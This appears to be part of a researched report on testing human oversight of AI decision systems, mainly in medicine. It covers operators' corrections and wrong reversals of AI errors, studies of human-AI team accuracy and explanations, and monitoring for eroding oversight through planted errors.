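| AI's errors in 1,000 decisions | Corrections | Wrong reversals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 35 | 155 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

The same operator halves the errors of a poor AI but almost triples those of a good one. Real operators would probably override the AI less as it improved, but also miss more of its errors. A test therefore has to use a realistic AI error rate to predict joint accuracy.

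A realistic error rate yields few errors to study. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, an operator would see about one error in 50 cases, so researchers often add errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These figures are good evidence that expertise gives only partial protection, but they can't predict accuracy in a clinic whose AI is wrong far less often. The sensible plan is to run one batch of cases at the realistic rate and another with added errors, and to report the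 results separately.

### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

An error count treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose 40 of the AI's 100 errors are missed illnesses and 60 are false alarms, and the first operator's changes break down as follows.

| | Missed illnesses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Operator's corrections | −10 | −50 | −60 |
| Operator's wrong reversals | +15 | +30 | +45 |
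| Operator with AI | 45 | 40 | 85 |

The operator has removed 20 false alarms and added five missed illnesses. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm rises from 40 × 10 + 60 = 460 to 45 × 10 + 40 = 490, even though there are fewer errors. The operator reduces total harm only if a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital has to set this ratio before the test, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose a ratio that makes the system look good.

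### What past experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of the older evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

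When people had to choose between fixed options, the pair scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone, but when they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair scored 0.19 above. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the 0.19 gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results involved creating something.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one research team's results, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it directly, that people who are good at a task are also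 better at telling when to trust the AI. The figures fit that explanation.

Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI, so the same researchers now run a review that updates itself. As of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Better models have therefore not closed this gap, and if anything, a stronger AI raises the standard that the pair has to meet.

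The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest did not measure the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers and a second company's model made small checks. Pairs did better where people and AI handled different parts of the job. This is a promising lead for designers, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

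*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more hopeful reading of the older studies. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis told participants whether their decisions had been right, and without such feedback people have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.31. In studies that gave both, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain and rests on 24 results. No study assigned feedback at random, so these results justify running that experiment but should not be relied on yet. Feedback is also hard to provide where outcomes take months.

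Talking with an AI may also help people make better decisions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, and GPT-4o alone got 71%. People who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than either. Even with a much weaker model, which scored 39% alone, people gained about 16 percentage points. Some of the gains came on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

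Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which the AI gave one-way advice with explanations. People who received this advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. The two datasets came from different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. Current models would also get more of these questions right alone, leaving a person less to add.

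In the same analysis, skill at working with the AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone, so a hospital that picks its overseers by their unaided test scores may not pick the best ones.

### Whether explanations catch the AI's mistakes

Regulators and designers often expect explanations to protect people from a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving clinicians some deliberately biased models. The 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

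| | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points, and even that could be due to chance. They made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians mostly did not use this evidence.

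The models in that trial could only highlight parts of an image, whereas language models can give reasons for a diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with a diagnosis alone and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but either gain could be due to chance. The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful.

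The researchers' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that visible reasoning helps doctors spot errors. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6%. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80%, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis), which accounts for some of the step-by-step format's benefit. The format kept an advantage when the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong. The list of five did worst, with radiologists following its top suggestion 80% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong.

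A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer easier to accept. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people check 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was wrong about six of them. One group saw only the system's verdicts. Another could explore charts on a dashboard, including SHAP values, and a third could ask questions of a chatbot that drew on the same evidence.

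| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a right first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

People gave the two explanation tools almost the same trust rating, 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, and found the chatbot slightly more useful. But chatbot users abandoned nearly all their right answers when the system was wrong, which a designer could not have predicted from those ratings.

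Both tools improved accuracy because people accepted more of the system's correct verdicts. But accepting every verdict would have scored 70%, and dashboard users beat that by only four points and chatbot users by one. Each group had 19 people, and the chatbot ran on an old model, so the difference between the tools needs confirming. Even so, talking to an AI evidently doesn't guarantee the gains that Riedl and Weidmann found. Their participants worked on the problem with the model, whereas the drone chatbot explained a verdict that another system had already reached.

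### How good could the decision have been?

An assessor needs to know what the best possible decision was before calling an operator biased. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the task, to work out the best decision.

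In a well-defined task, researchers tell participants which situations are possible, which actions they can take and how each result will be scored. They also explain how the information on the screen relates to the actual situation, which usually includes how common each situation is. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed.

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
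|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

With these payoffs, booking is best only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. At 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents, so a sensible person doesn't book. Six times out of ten the flight then leaves on time, and researchers who score decisions by what happened would count the decision as a mistake. If they also never explained the payoffs, a participant who tried to be right as often as possible would book, and might look biased.

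This criticism doesn't overturn the comparisons of average accuracy, because a randomised experiment can still show that an AI made decisions more accurate, as Hullman and colleagues accept. But such an experiment can't show that people used the AI badly unless they had what they needed to use it well.

The best achievable result is also a fairer target than perfection. In the example of 200 invented patients, a doctor's suspicion was low or high and a model gave a risk of 40% or 60%. Going by suspicion alone, the doctor is right about whether a patient is ill in 128 cases (64%), and the model alone is right in 120 (60%). The best way to use both is to judge a patient healthy only when suspicion is low and the model's risk is 40%, which is right in 136 cases (68%). If the doctor reaches 66% with the model, they have achieved half of the possible gain over suspicion alone, even though 66%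 would look like a failure against a standard of 100%.

When an operator and AI together fall short of their best achievable result, the assessor can look for the cause. The operator may not have known how common the illness was, or may have misread the display, combined the evidence badly, or estimated the risk well but chosen the wrong action. Asking the operator for a probability as well as a decision helps the assessor distinguish a bad estimate from a bad choice.

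### When the AI does better alone

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 alone also beat every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, and the clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* did not measurably improve on their AI's results. A hospital with results like these has to explain why a person should still make the decision.

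The usual argument for keeping an operator is that a person will catch the AI's rare disastrous errors. Ordinary accuracy tests provide little evidence about how often these errors occur. If an AI makes none in 3,000 test cases, its true rate could still plausibly be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100 disasters a year in a service that makes 100,000 decisions. But an assessor can test whether operators would catch such errors by staging them and counting how many the operators stop. If they stop very few, the risk of rare disasters is a reason to build a better safeguard rather than rely on the operator.

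A related argument is that people adapt when conditions change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Assessors can test the operator and the AI together on data from other hospitals and machines, but only for changes that someone has thought of. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Jabbour and colleagues used biased models to simulate a model gone wrong, and clinicians did much worse with them than unaided.

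People and AI systems also make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either kind alone. This supports collecting separate judgements from people and machines and combining them by a rule more strongly than it supports showing a doctor the AI's answer and letting them change it.

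Accountability is a separate argument for keeping a person involved. A patient's family may reasonably want a person to answer for a decision, and the law may require human oversight regardless of accuracy. Experiments can't settle whether the law should require it, but they can show whether the person held accountable had the time and means to change the outcome.

Values are a similar case. An accuracy test needs a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, which the test can't supply. Patients may disagree about that ratio, and a doctor who asks them can learn something that isn't in the model's inputs. A test can check whether doctors' overrides follow their patients' wishes.

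The arguments against keeping the operator are that wrong reversals harm patients, review takes time from other work, and a signature can make an unchecked decision look checked. A test can measure the first two directly. If an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and the operator corrects 12 of them, the two together will make more errors than the AI alone if the operator wrongly reverses more than 12 of the 980 correct decisions, or 1.2%. Few operators are likely to keep their wrong reversals that low.

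If the AI still performs better after the hospital has weighted the errors, tried other conditions and staged failures, routine case-by-case overrides are hard to defend on safety grounds. Doctors could still check the inputs, supply facts the model lacks, decide the kinds of case where their overrides have been right more than half the time, and keep the power to stop the system. The hospital should then test the new arrangement, because dividing the work differently creates new ways to fail.

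### Signs that control is eroding

Good results in a trial may not last once the system is in routine use. To notice a decline, an organisation needs to record the operator's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. It should examine every kind of change between the first and final decisions, including unexpected ones. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion was also correct.

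Each warning sign in the records can have a harmless explanation, so it should lead to a check before anyone acts on it.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators override less often | The AI has improved | Plant known errors and count how many they catch |
| Reviews get shorter | Cases are easier, or operators have had practice | Time an expert on a sample of the same cases |
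| Operators more often give up a right first answer | The mix of cases has changed | Review those cases for a common cause |
| First judgements get less accurate | Cases are harder | Give operators a fixed set of test cases without the AI |
| Overrides jump after one conspicuous error | The AI really has got worse | Compare its error rate before and after |
| Overrides don't change what happens | The records are late | Follow a sample through to the patient or machine |

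A sudden rise in overrides deserves as much attention as a drop. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was still performing as well as they should have expected.

Outcomes alone are a poor guide to whether an override was right, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Planting errors in the AI's output avoids this problem because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. The software must block any action that follows from a planted error, and it should notify the operator immediately afterwards that the error was planted. This also gives operators the feedback that most experiments leave out.

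When a test uses few planted errors, the share an operator catches varies by chance from month to month. An operator who normally catches 60% will usually catch between 8 and 16 out of 20, so catching 9 in one month is little evidence of a decline, but catching only 5 needs an explanation. If the rate stays low, the organisation should cut the caseload or redesign the task, and stop counting the review as a safeguard until the rate recovers.
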